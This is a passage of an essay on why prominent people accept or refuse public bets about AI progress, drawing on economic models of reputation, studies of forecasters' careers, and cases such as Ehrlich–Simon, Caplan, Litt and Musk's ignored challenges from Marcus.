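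People may also stay silent because their audience might disagree about what it wants to hear. In Bond and Zeng's model, a firm doesn't know whether its investors prefer steady or volatile returns. If the firm dislikes risk and its returns are extreme in either direction, silence is safest. An AI forecaster may similarly have some followers who would admire a bet on catastrophe and others who would find it ghoulish.

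### When a dare works

In Harbaugh's model of embarrassment, one bet on fixed terms can have several stable outcomes. If the audience expects everyone to accept, a person who refuses appears to lack confidence, so even people with doubts may accept. If the audience expects everyone to refuse, refusing reveals nothing, and people have little reason to risk accepting. In another possible outcome, only confident people accept. Very good terms favour acceptance, and very bad terms favour refusal.

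Someone who issues a dare is trying to move people from one of these outcomes to another by presenting refusal as an admission of weakness. This works only if the audience expects people to accept. A dare is also stronger when people know a lot about their own ability, because refusing then reveals more about it. The same is true when skill makes little difference to the result, since losing is then less revealing. Harbaugh finds that in both cases the embarrassment premium can become negative, meaning that people will accept a slightly unfavourable bet to avoid the shame of refusing.

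Most audiences don't expect a famous AI researcher to accept a stranger's bet, so refusing may not hurt the researcher's reputation at all, and a stranger's dare should usually fail. A dare might work on someone whose standing depends on forecasters and rationalist bloggers. Many of them expect people to back their claims with bets, so refusing could hurt that person's reputation a good deal.

Dares usually work in contests like races, where people may suspect that someone who refuses is slow. A bet on AI mostly tests whether a person can judge the odds, and good judges turn down bad bets. In Harbaugh's model, refusing a bet doesn't change a person's reputation if only skill at judging odds matters and nobody sees how the bet would have turned out.

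### Refusing a bet whose outcome everyone will see

With AI, people usually do see how a declined bet would have turned out, so declining is also a gamble. For example, the US government will publish GDP figures whether or not anyone bets on them.

In an example from Harbaugh's paper, skilled people can tell whether a bet is better or worse than it looks, and unskilled people are guessing. A long shot that appears to have a 20% chance of winning really has either a 36% or a 4% chance. The audience expects people to accept if the bet looks good to them and refuse if it doesn't. Starting from a reputation of 0.5, the results are:

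| Bet | Accepts and wins | Accepts and loses | Refuses a bet that would have won | Refuses a bet that would have lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% long shot | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 80% near-certainty | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Refusing a long shot that then wins looks much worse than accepting one that loses. With a near-certainty, accepting it and losing looks much worse. People who turned down MacAskill's side of the growth bet could therefore look foolish if explosive growth arrives. Turning down Moll's side would hurt a person's reputation much less if growth stayed normal, since hardly anyone would be surprised.

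This makes refusal riskier than the reputational argument assumes, but probably not by much, because the audience has to remember, perhaps seven years later, who refused what, and most people other than the challenger won't. The model also leaves out what the person said in public. Someone who predicted explosive growth but declined to bet on it would still get credit if the prediction came true. If it didn't, the mistake would be on record anyway as long as the prediction was clear enough to be wrong, so vague forecasters benefit most from refusing.

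Social expectations still matter when the outcome is public. If everyone refuses, or everyone accepts, the audience can't learn anything about skill by comparing a person's choice with the result. Harbaugh finds that doing what people expect is then safest for a person's reputation. As long as well-known people normally refuse bets, each has a reason to keep refusing.

### The dispute over what a refusal shows

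Caplan has for years defended the harshest interpretation of refusing to bet. In Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, he writes that if you refuse to bet at all, you show that "deep down, you know that you don't know what you're talking about". When someone asked in 2013 why advocates of betting didn't bet more, he replied in a tweet, reproduced by Econlib (2013), that getting people who are wrong to bet was like pulling teeth.

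Two other economists, Tyler Cowen and Noah Smith, think bets are a poor guide to belief. In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan sums up their view as portfolios revealing beliefs, and bets revealing personality and public posturing. Smith argues from finance that a bet's risk depends on what else the bettor owns, so nobody can interpret the bet in isolation. He once made bets with two people who each thought him an idiot for it, but he had arranged the bets so that he couldn't lose. Commenters on *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* mention Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes. If they didn't exist, winning would have been some consolation for the years he had spent studying them.

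Cowen made a broader version of the argument in a July 2013 exchange with Tabarrok, which began as a dispute with Caplan and ran on Cowen and Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution (*Bets and Beliefs* (2013) gives Tabarrok's side). He argued that people show what they think by whom they marry, how they spend their money and what they do with their time. A $100 bet is trivial next to a career, and he compared small bets to loyalty to a sports team.

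Tabarrok answered that there are far more possible futures than assets to invest in, so a portfolio can reveal only a few coarse beliefs. Most bets are also hard to cancel out with another bet, though Smith managed it. Caplan added that people keep their decisions in separate mental compartments. They may hardly think about inflation when they choose a pension fund, but they certainly do when they bet on it. Cowen reasonably replied that if people think so little about their portfolios, a small bet won't matter to them either, and they can make it for fun without believing in it.

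Cowen is right that some careers in AI are enormous bets. The founder of an AI company has staked far more on progress than any challenger could offer. But a career reveals only roughly what a person believes. Founding a company could make sense to someone who thinks human-level AI by 2030 is 90% likely, or to someone who thinks it is 20% likely but would be very profitable.

The economist Eli Dourado argues in *Some points on betting* that people already depend too heavily on their own success, and that betting on their beliefs makes them depend on it even more. By this logic, a cautious founder should bet against rapid progress as insurance, which followers would surely see as hypocrisy. Dourado still thinks refusals to bet are informative, because the prospect of winning should often outweigh these drawbacks. That seems right for large bets at generous odds, but a small advantage on a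 $100 bet is worth only a few dollars, which is less than an afternoon spent haggling over terms is worth.

Cowen also asks why people who can see the future don't run successful hedge funds. Caplan replies, convincingly, that he might correctly predict that unemployment will fall to 4%, but he can't profit by buying stocks if the stock market already expects this. To profit from a bet, he needs only one person who disagrees. Similarly, someone can expect rapid AI progress and still not think AI stocks are underpriced.

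Cowen also worries that an obligation to bet would act as a tax on ideas. Caplan concedes part of this in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* on Bet On It, where he says the norm taxes people who think out loud and then won't back down under criticism. Dourado suspects the norm would also push people towards conventional views, since nobody challenges those.

Sumner is the best counterexample to Caplan's reading. He wrote at Econlib that he gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning the 2024 election when betting markets gave about 60% to 65%. He didn't bet because a small win wasn't worth the trouble of opening an account, not because he doubted his forecast. Trump went on to win. Sumner would also feel bad about taking $50 from a friend, he isn't sure that strangers would pay up, and a large stake would be his wife's money as well as his. He has no ethical objection to betting, but he objects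 philosophically that markets and business cycles are mostly unpredictable, and that a cult of betting encourages people to treat economics as a forecasting contest when it should be about policy.

A commenter, Don Geddis, replied that friends could bet trivial sums and still benefit from having to say exactly what they mean. That answers most of the practical objections. Someone who regularly gives probabilities about AI can't use the philosophical one, since they are already in the forecasting contest. But anyone can give the practical reasons, including people who are bluffing. The more people like Sumner there are, the less anyone can conclude from a refusal. Caplan's inference is much stronger for someone who claims near-certainty, turns down every offer at generous odds and never gives a reason.

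### How accepting can look bad

Hanson's list of the bad impressions a bet can make helps explain why audiences forgive refusals. If an audience thinks betting is rude, it will see declining as good manners. The list, in Overcoming Bias, is informal speculation, and Hanson admits that he was slow to analyse the drawbacks of bets because he advocated them. He doesn't discuss fame, but some of the impressions he lists should trouble well-known people more than they trouble other people.

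- **Greed.** People like to think that experts speak for the benefit of their listeners, and a bet shows that the expert hopes to gain. A public intellectual who warns of catastrophe has more to lose from this impression than an anonymous commenter. Giving the winnings to charity may not help much, as Hanson thinks it looks like bringing money-lenders into a temple.
- **Dominance.** Conversations are supposed to ignore wealth, and bets favour people who have more of it. A billionaire who bets $10,000 against a student risks looking like a bully, even if the student proposed the bet.
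- **Conflict.** A bet can look like a declaration of hostility between people who are meant to be allies. This matters most to someone who has to work with both sides, such as the head of a research institute.
- **Caring too much.** In many academic circles it looks bad to be very invested in a particular claim. A senior figure who is supposed to be above the fray has more detachment to lose.
- **Provinciality.** Because people associate bets with sport, a bet can make a forecaster look like a fan of one team. This would hurt someone whose authority depends on seeming impartial.

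Imprudence probably matters less, because a rich celebrity can easily afford a bet that would look reckless for a student. Hanson's remaining item, disloyalty, applies more to betting markets than to bets between two people, because quoting a market's odds brings outsiders' opinions into a conversation among insiders.

### What the challenger gains

Accepting a bet also gives the challenger attention. An unknown person who bets against a celebrity reaches the celebrity's audience at once, and the acceptance suggests that the disagreement is worth taking seriously. The challenger gets both benefits even if they lose.

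The challenger's gain doesn't necessarily hurt the well-known person, since one person's reputation can rise without another's falling. It hurts them only if the two compete for something scarce, such as interviews or influence over a policy, or if the well-known person thinks the challenger's views are dangerous and shouldn't get more publicity. The odds can limit the damage, because a well-known person who bets at 50 to 1 shows everyone that they find the challenger's view very unlikely.

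The number of challengers may be a bigger problem, and not only because of the nuisance Sumner dreaded. Accepting one challenge makes it harder to refuse the next. A person who never bets can turn down any offer without revealing anything about the claim, because they would have refused whatever they believed. MacAskill and Moll can no longer use that excuse. If either refuses a similar bet on similar terms, people will reasonably wonder whether he has changed his mind.

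## Do well-known forecasters pay more for being wrong?

Mistakes seem to harm professional forecasters most early in their careers, before many people have heard of them, which is close to the opposite of what the reputational argument requires. The people who have lost public bets on AI also show little visible damage to their reputations, though there are few of them and none is nearly as famous as Musk.

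### Established forecasters take more risks

An economist who forecasts 2% growth when everyone else does will be wrong along with them if growth turns out to be zero, while one who forecasts 5% will stand out whether right or wrong. Researchers call forecasts far from the average "bold" or "radical", and they are the closest thing in ordinary professional life to a bet against the rest of the field. If well-known forecasters lose more from being wrong than they gain from being right, they should avoid bold forecasts.

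The evidence mostly suggests that being wrong hurts well-known forecasters less. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied economists in a Business Week survey. Lamont suspected that forecasters don't always publish what they really expect, because they also use forecasts to influence what people think of their ability. If so, their forecasts should change as their standing changes. Economists did make more radical forecasts as they became older and more established. Radical forecasts were generally less accurate, so these economists' accuracy worsened significantly as their careers advanced.

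Research on stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, is more direct because it includes what happened to people who were wrong. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold ones, even after controlling for accuracy. Consistent with this risk, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to publish early, and revised their forecasts more often. An earlier version of the paper (Kubik and colleagues, 1999) likewise reported that older analysts tended to publish before younger ones and to deviate more from the consensus.

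Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, also found that boldness increased with experience and with the analyst's past accuracy. The analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than the ones that followed the crowd, so experienced analysts may be bold because they know something others don't. That explanation doesn't fit Lamont's radical economists, who were less accurate.

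A long record protects a forecaster from the effect of a single miss. Suppose an audience judges people by the share of their forecasts that came true, and a newcomer has been right 7 times out of 10 while a veteran has been right 70 times out of 100. One more miss lowers the newcomer from 70% to 64% and the veteran to 69.3%, so the newcomer's fall is about nine times as large. One more hit would instead raise the newcomer to 73% and the veteran to 70.3%.

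But a veteran analyst may be unknown outside a few investment firms. Veterans have also kept their jobs through years in which employers dismissed colleagues for bad forecasts, so employers have good reason to forgive them a miss. And dismissal is a threshold like the one an authority must stay above, but it lies near the bottom of the profession, where the novices are. A celebrity might be close to a different threshold near the top, which data on dismissals wouldn't reveal.

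### Whether names are attached

Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) checked a working version of Lamont's paper against a second survey of economists, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and found the opposite result. Stark attributes this to a difference in method between the two surveys, and suggests a more general theory of forecasting that would account for both.

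Anonymity probably explains the difference. Business Week printed forecasters' names, while the Philadelphia survey publishes individual forecasts under code numbers, so outsiders can't credit or blame an economist for a particular forecast. If so, established economists take risks only when their names are attached to their forecasts.

This would count against the reputational argument, but it would make sense if correct forecasts attract more attention than wrong ones. An economist who alone predicts a recession may be interviewed about it for years, while hardly anyone remembers a predicted recession that never came. An established economist can then risk several wrong forecasts in the hope of one spectacular success.

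### Why a bet may be different

A defender of the reputational argument can answer that a bold forecast that fails is easier to explain away than a lost bet. An economist whose growth forecast was wrong can blame an oil shock, and nobody formally rules on the forecast before people move on to next year's. A bet has written resolution criteria and an opponent with good reason to announce the result.

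This answer works better against Lamont than against Hong and colleagues. Companies report earnings to the cent, so an analyst's miss is about as clear as a lost bet, yet employers were still more lenient with experienced analysts. But analysts can be publicly wrong many times a year, so each miss matters less than a bet a forecaster makes once in a decade.

A better answer is that analysts can't stay silent, because their employers pay them to publish a number. They can only choose between a safe forecast and a bold one. A well-known person offered a bet can decline, usually with little consequence. Experience could therefore make people bolder when they have to forecast, but more reluctant to volunteer for a test. That would explain both why experienced analysts are bolder and why senior experts, according to Tetlock, were less eager than their juniors to enter forecasting tournaments.

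### How audiences judge a miss

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on forecasters and their audiences. One participant, the reporter, privately received some information about an unknown state of the world and sent a message about it to another participant, the evaluator. The evaluator then learned the truth and assessed how well informed the reporter was. Reporters wanted to look well informed. The experimenters varied how uncertain the truth was beforehand.

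Reporters who want to look right have more reason to be honest when the truth is uncertain. Suppose either A or B is true, and a reporter's information is correct 70% of the time. If A and B are equally likely at first and the reporter's information points to B, then B has a 70% chance of being true, so honestly saying B also gives the reporter the best chance of looking right. But if everyone already thinks A is 80% likely, the same information raises the chance of B from 20% to only about 37%. A reporter who wants to look right will then say A, and the audience won't hear about the evidence for B.

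Reporters tended to be more truthful when the truth was more uncertain, but they misreported a great deal, even when honesty could have been a stable strategy. The published version of the paper (2023) also reports that evaluators had trouble working out what reporters were doing. Evaluators cared more about accuracy when the truth was easy to guess. They should have cared less, because an accurate message then reveals little about the reporter, since an uninformed person would probably have sent the same one.

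If real audiences behave like these evaluators, they punish forecasters too much for missing something that looked predictable and give them too much credit for safe predictions. Most interesting questions about AI are highly uncertain, so forecasters should have less reason to hide their views on them. The experiment doesn't show whether famous people are punished more than obscure ones for being wrong, because none of the reporters had a public reputation to lose.

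In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommends judging experts by how accurate they turn out to be, which gives them a strong incentive to reveal what they know. A public bet judges them in roughly this way. But the reporters in the experiment had to send a message, whereas an expert outside the laboratory may respond to stricter judgement by saying nothing.

Science offers a closer comparison of eminent and ordinary people who turn out to be wrong. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that after scientists had a paper retracted, citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% compared with those of similar scientists without a retraction. Citations fell further for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones, but only if the retraction involved fraud or misconduct. The researchers found no evidence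 of a difference after honest mistakes.

A lost bet is normally an honest mistake. If forecasting works like science, losing should damage a famous person's reputation no more than anyone else's, while refusing to pay or quibbling about the terms might damage it much more. But the people who cite scientific papers are specialists who can tell error from fraud, whereas a famous AI forecaster's followers may see only that the forecaster lost.

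The public doesn't seem to demand much accuracy from forecasters. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on about two decades of predictions by political experts and found that the better-known experts tended to be less accurate. Being wrong evidently hadn't stopped them from becoming well known. But they had given Tetlock their forecasts in confidence, so their audiences never saw the scores, and the study can't show how an audience would react to seeing a favourite expert lose a bet.

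### What happened to people who lost

Only a handful of people have lost well-documented public bets about the future, too few to estimate how much losing damages a reputation on average. Even if losing seriously damaged the reputation of one loser in three, four losers picked at random would all escape such damage about 20% of the time. The known losers aren't a random sample either, because anyone who quietly stopped making public forecasts after losing would be hard to find. Nobody seems to have surveyed their audiences before and after the losses, but we can check whether people went on inviting them to speak, hiring them, giving them prizes and betting with them.

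#### Ehrlich and Simon

Ehrlich was already famous for *The Population Bomb*, his 1968 bestseller predicting mass famine, when he lost his bet with Simon. He expected a growing population to make raw materials scarcer, while Simon expected people to find more of them or switch to substitutes. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues picked five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

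The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, and the basket still became much cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Losing the bet seems not to have hurt Ehrlich's standing with scientific institutions. That same year he received a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, a major award in ecology, and in 2012 the Royal Society elected him a foreign member. Among economists and others who share Simon's optimism, the bet became a standard example of a famous expert being wrong. The loss therefore damaged his reputation mainly among people who already disagreed with him.

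The bet's effect on Ehrlich's reputation is also hard to separate from the effect of his failed famine predictions. Critics would have had plenty to say about him anyway, but the bet probably made their criticism easier to convey, since a cheque is easier to remember than a detailed argument about food production. Few of them mention luck, though Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900.

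Ehrlich was still willing to bet after he lost. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 environmental trends. Simon turned it down because he wanted to bet on human welfare instead.

#### Cowen and Caplan

After losing a bet to Caplan about US unemployment, Cowen complained that betting locks people into positions and makes the ending about "the relative status of the people in question". He wrote that it also leaves the winner in a celebratory mood, which lowers the quality of the discussion. Caplan quoted and answered these remarks in a February 2016 post at Econlib. He agreed that status was partly at stake and thought this was "all for the good". He argued that a lost bet is a reason to have less confidence in the loser's theory and judgement, though it doesn't prove that either is bad.

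Some readers did think less of Cowen, though more for complaining than for losing. One said his objections sounded like sour grapes because he made them after he lost, although he had already criticised betting in 2013. Another wrote, "Caplan 1, Cowen 0". Caplan's celebrations also annoyed people. One reader called them a bit tone deaf, and another called them unseemly but apologised after rereading the post.

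Cowen comes closest to supporting the reputational argument, because he was well known and said that the loss had become a matter of status. There is no sign that the loss did lasting harm, but it may still have made betting less attractive to him. The argument depends only on well-known people expecting losing to be unpleasant.

#### Three AI bets

The best evidence about AI comes from three sets of bets with overlapping participants. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who research trends in AI, bet together against rapid progress and lost. Barnett then bet on rapid progress against Caplan, and Besiroglu did the same against the mathematician Daniel Litt.

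| Losing or trailing side | Opponent | Deadline | Stake | Opponent's stake | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Tomás B. | January 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Nathan Helm-Burger | January 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 25% |
| Caplan | Barnett | January 2029 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| Litt | Besiroglu | March 2030 | $750 | $250 | 75% |

The implied probabilities are for the side named first. By Harbaugh's account, Litt should have feared embarrassment the most, because he was the only one of them whose odds made him the favourite.

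#### Barnett and Besiroglu concede

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong claimed there was a better than 30% chance that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away. Barnett and Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* by offering a bet on seven milestones. The milestones included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score above 90% on the MATH set of competition problems, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any. Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one milestone happened by the deadline.

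The offer attracted more criticism than the loss did. Some readers called it misleading because it came without arguments, and others pointed out that people who expect catastrophe have little use for money in 2030. One complained that people with long timelines can look virtuous by offering bets from a "calm, unbothered position". Others thought the odds implied the timelines that Barnett and Besiroglu were arguing against. But the person whose post had raised the alarm withdrew it at once as unconstructive and praised their reply, so the two gained credit for offering to bet before anyone knew who was right.

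Within months, AI systems had improved sharply on MATH, and Barnett put his chance of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. He wrote that he was a bit worried that "my credibility will blow up if I lose". A reader told him that losing wouldn't affect his credibility much, since making a bet was virtuous and few people had wanted to take it. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline, and both paid.

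People can explain away a lost bet too, if they are willing to go into detail, as Barnett was. He had looked through the MATH problems and estimated that about 80% needed only routine methods. At first he concluded that the test had been surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He had also overlooked that spending on computing power would reach his threshold if the trend continued. Except for the dish-washing robot, he thought he had chosen almost every milestone badly. Someone on the other side of the bet disagreed, and thought Barnett should expect powerful AI considerably sooner. Barnett did move his median date for AI to radically transform human life, from about 2070 to 2047.

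In his explanation, Barnett had to say publicly that he was shocked by his own reasoning, which a forecaster with a large hostile audience might be reluctant to do. His readers mostly saw the explanation as a service, but they belonged to one of the few communities that admire betting for its own sake. Other audiences might have been less kind.

Barnett's credibility doesn't seem to have collapsed. By January 2023 he had already said that he would probably lose, and Caplan still accepted him as an opponent. Besiroglu went on to co-found Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, and made further public bets, including the one against Litt. Neither was a celebrity in 2022, so their experience is better evidence of how losing affects lesser-known people than of how it affects well-known ones. Both also did better after changing their minds about the pace of progress.

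#### Caplan's unbroken record

Caplan had more to lose, because he is known for winning bets. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Caplan (2023) explained in *AI Bet!* that he thought at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold. Caplan would grade the exams himself, and Barnett could appeal to Tabarrok if the grading seemed unfair.

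Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me", Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He didn't concede, because he still gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. To check whether GPT-4 had already seen the answers, he gave it an exam from a new course. It got the top mark, he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Early in 2025 the prediction-market site Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning.

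In April 2023 the Guardian interviewed Caplan under a headline that began *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). He had won all 23 of his settled bets, and the Guardian ran the story because he seemed about to lose one. That supports the idea that losses attract more attention than wins. But a large new audience also learned about the 23 wins, which had presumably never brought him so much coverage individually. Caplan told the interviewer that "sometimes you're wrong" and that he had rethought his view.

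How much one loss should hurt Caplan's reputation depends on the kind of bets he has been winning. He has argued at Econlib that one win could be luck, but that someone who wins 14 out of 14 almost certainly has better judgement. That would be right if skilled forecasters won 70% of such bets and unskilled ones 40%. After 23 wins, an audience that was initially undecided would put the odds that he is skilled at about 390,000 to 1. A loss would halve those odds, and the audience would still be almost certain of his skill.

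But Caplan told the Guardian that he almost always bets "against drama", and people without much skill can often win such bets. Suppose that skilled forecasters win 95% of them and unskilled ones 90%. After 23 wins, the same audience should put the probability that he is skilled at only 0.78, and one loss would reduce it to 0.63, canceling the effect of nearly 13 wins. A perfect record built on safe bets is therefore less impressive than it looks and easier to damage. After a loss, people who know only that he has never lost could also no longer describe him that way.

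Caplan evidently can bear the prospect of losing publicly. He announced his own bad news, wrote several blog posts about it, and was still betting on AI in 2026, according to his *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). As an advocate of betting, he has an unusual reason to do this, since refusing to bet or sulking about a loss would hurt his reputation more than losing.

#### Litt gives up early

Litt, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, was known for pushing back against hype about AI and mathematics. In March 2025 he made fun of such hype on X, and the discussion that followed led to a bet with Besiroglu. According to *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), they bet on whether AI could by March 2030 produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. It would have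 to do so without detailed mathematical guidance, on a computing budget of $100,000 per paper. Litt himself would judge whether it had succeeded.

In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, Litt said the models were "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory. In February 2026 he published an essay that Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quoted at length. He now expected to lose the bet, and he thought he had been miscalibrated even about the models that already existed. He added that his miscalibration had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content, which had been mostly cautious.

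People still treated Litt as an authority after he admitted this. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI asked Litt to help verify the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. He also co-wrote a companion paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers would have accepted such a proof for the *Annals* without hesitation if a human had submitted it. The result came close to deciding the bet, though the problem is in geometry rather than number theory.

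Litt conceded in early August, less than 18 months into a five-year bet, just after OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems. No AI had yet met the bet's terms, but he expected one to do so very soon. He told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he had been wrong about both the timing and how it would happen. He had imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models turned out to be very good at a small part of mathematics, and so superhuman in some respects that they could do without several skills human mathematicians need.

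The concession brought him at least one interview that he wouldn't otherwise have had. In September the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published another, Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), in which he explained what AI could and couldn't do in mathematics. Losing may not have helped him, since mathematicians who understood AI were in great demand in 2026, and he might have been in greater demand if he had been right. But if he lost any standing, it wasn't enough to stop OpenAI, his colleagues or interviewers from asking for his opinion.

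The results of autumn 2026 came too late to affect the bet, but they made Litt's concession look wise. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code, which independent mathematicians had confirmed with several proof-checking programs. Someone determined not to pay Besiroglu could still have objected that a mathematician had been involved, or that 17 million lines of code were not a paper. Litt was the judge of his own bet and could have upheld either objection, but he would then have had to explain why the Riemann hypothesis didn't count.

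## Which well-known people have been challenged to bet on AI, and what did they do?

People who refuse to bet are harder to study than those who accepted and have lost or expect to lose, such as Caplan and Litt, because most challenges to famous people happen in replies and private messages that leave little trace. Six offers involving well-known figures had terms clear enough to compare. Elon Musk ignored two, the blogger Scott Alexander answered one by proposing a later date, and the other three became bets.

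### The offers Musk ignored

In late May 2022, Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. The next day Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of current AI methods, published an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000 that Musk was wrong.

Marcus proposed five tests for AI: explaining what is happening in a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these in 2029. Marcus named no odds, so he presumably meant even money.

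Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that Musk had not responded to the challenge, though others had. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other supporters brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet online next to a related one between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. A conference offered to host a debate.

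The terms were reasonably fair to Musk. Anyone who thinks an event will probably happen should be glad to bet on it at even money. Only the cooking test needs a robot, so Musk could have won with software alone. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he was happy with Marcus's definition of AGI. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to pass all three tests. He thought this was obvious, but Musk might well have objected if he had already accepted the bet.

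Musk's chances of winning have also improved since 2022. Marcus put the mathematical test last because it demanded the most expertise. But by autumn 2026 AI was producing proofs that proof-checking programs could verify, so that test now looks achievable. If AI can also pass two of the other tests by 2029, Musk would have won the bet he ignored.

The second offer was much worse for Musk. In 2024 he guessed that AI smarter than any one human would exist "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about it and got no answer.

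"If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either," Marcus wrote. He took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. To win, Marcus and Hankejh would have needed only one intellectual task that the best humans could do and AI couldn't, and Marcus thought there might be millions.

Musk would have lost the bet. Soon after the deadline, Alexander (2026) reported in *Links For February 2026* that two physicists disagreed about a published paper whose main idea came from GPT-5. One called the paper an interesting exploration and the other called it "science slop", but they agreed it wasn't a breakthrough. Human physicists had been making breakthroughs for centuries, so Marcus would have had his example.

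Bad odds are enough to explain why Musk ignored the second offer. Someone who meant the "probably" should have accepted an even-money bet, but Musk had made a casual guess about something very unlikely, and betting on it at those odds would have been foolish even in private.

The 2022 offer is a better test of the reputational explanation, because Musk had a real chance of winning. He stood to gain only money he didn't need from a less famous critic, while Marcus could have mentioned a loss for the rest of his career. Marcus also made the offer unpleasant to accept. Most of his letter lists reasons why Musk was wrong, introduced with "before I take your money", and the first is that Musk's record of predicting dates was "spotty".

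But Musk may just not have cared about the bet. To someone with $200 billion, $10 million is the same share of wealth as $5 is to someone with $100,000, so raising the stake was unlikely to interest him. Two years after the first offer, he also made a bolder prediction with a much closer date, which is odd if he was protecting a reputation as a forecaster. According to Marcus, Musk had also been promising since 2015 that self-driving cars would arrive within about two years.

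Reputational stakes could still explain why Musk ignored Marcus. These predictions may have done his reputation little harm because he never bet on them, and he could safely keep making them as long as he kept ignoring Marcus. But his silence is also consistent with indifference, and nothing else he did shows which explanation is right. We would know more if he had proposed his own terms or explained why he never bets.

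A reader of Marcus's newsletter set up a prediction market on the 2024 offer, and 93% of the participants, including Marcus, thought that Musk wouldn't accept, so the offer put little pressure on Musk. Marcus was willing to risk $1 million but thought he would probably never have to, so it also put less pressure on him than the sums suggest. Meanwhile, the first offer had brought his newsletter nearly 10,000 views within hours and extensive news coverage within a week. An offer to someone who is expected to refuse is therefore weaker evidence of confidence than a signed bet.

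### Alexander's counter-offer

Freddie deBoer, the writer who objected to fuzzy terms like AGI, tried to avoid them by proposing a bet on economic statistics. In February 2026 he offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. Alexander writes the popular blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years.

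His definition of normal had 17 conditions, which Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces in full. Most of the limits were very wide, but deBoer would lose if even one condition failed. The conditions allowed unemployment as high as 18%. GDP could be 30% lower or 35% higher than in February 2026, after inflation, and the S&P 500 share index could fall by 60% or rise by 225%. The combined number of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers could fall by 45%.

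The bet was closer than it looked because it had so many conditions. If each of 17 independent conditions had a 97% chance of holding, all of them would hold only 60% of the time. Traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning in February, and Kling independently guessed about 60%.

People worried most about the clause that no occupational category in the official statistics would lose half its jobs. DeBoer didn't say how narrow a category could be. Kling pointed out that deBoer could lose because a tiny category had shrunk from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, and a Manifold trader suggested interpreters and translators, who were already vulnerable to AI. In April, traders in a separate Manifold market, *Will the US economy still be normal*, put the chance of this condition holding at 71%, the lowest of the conditions shown. The next lowest was the limit on productivity growth, at 78%.

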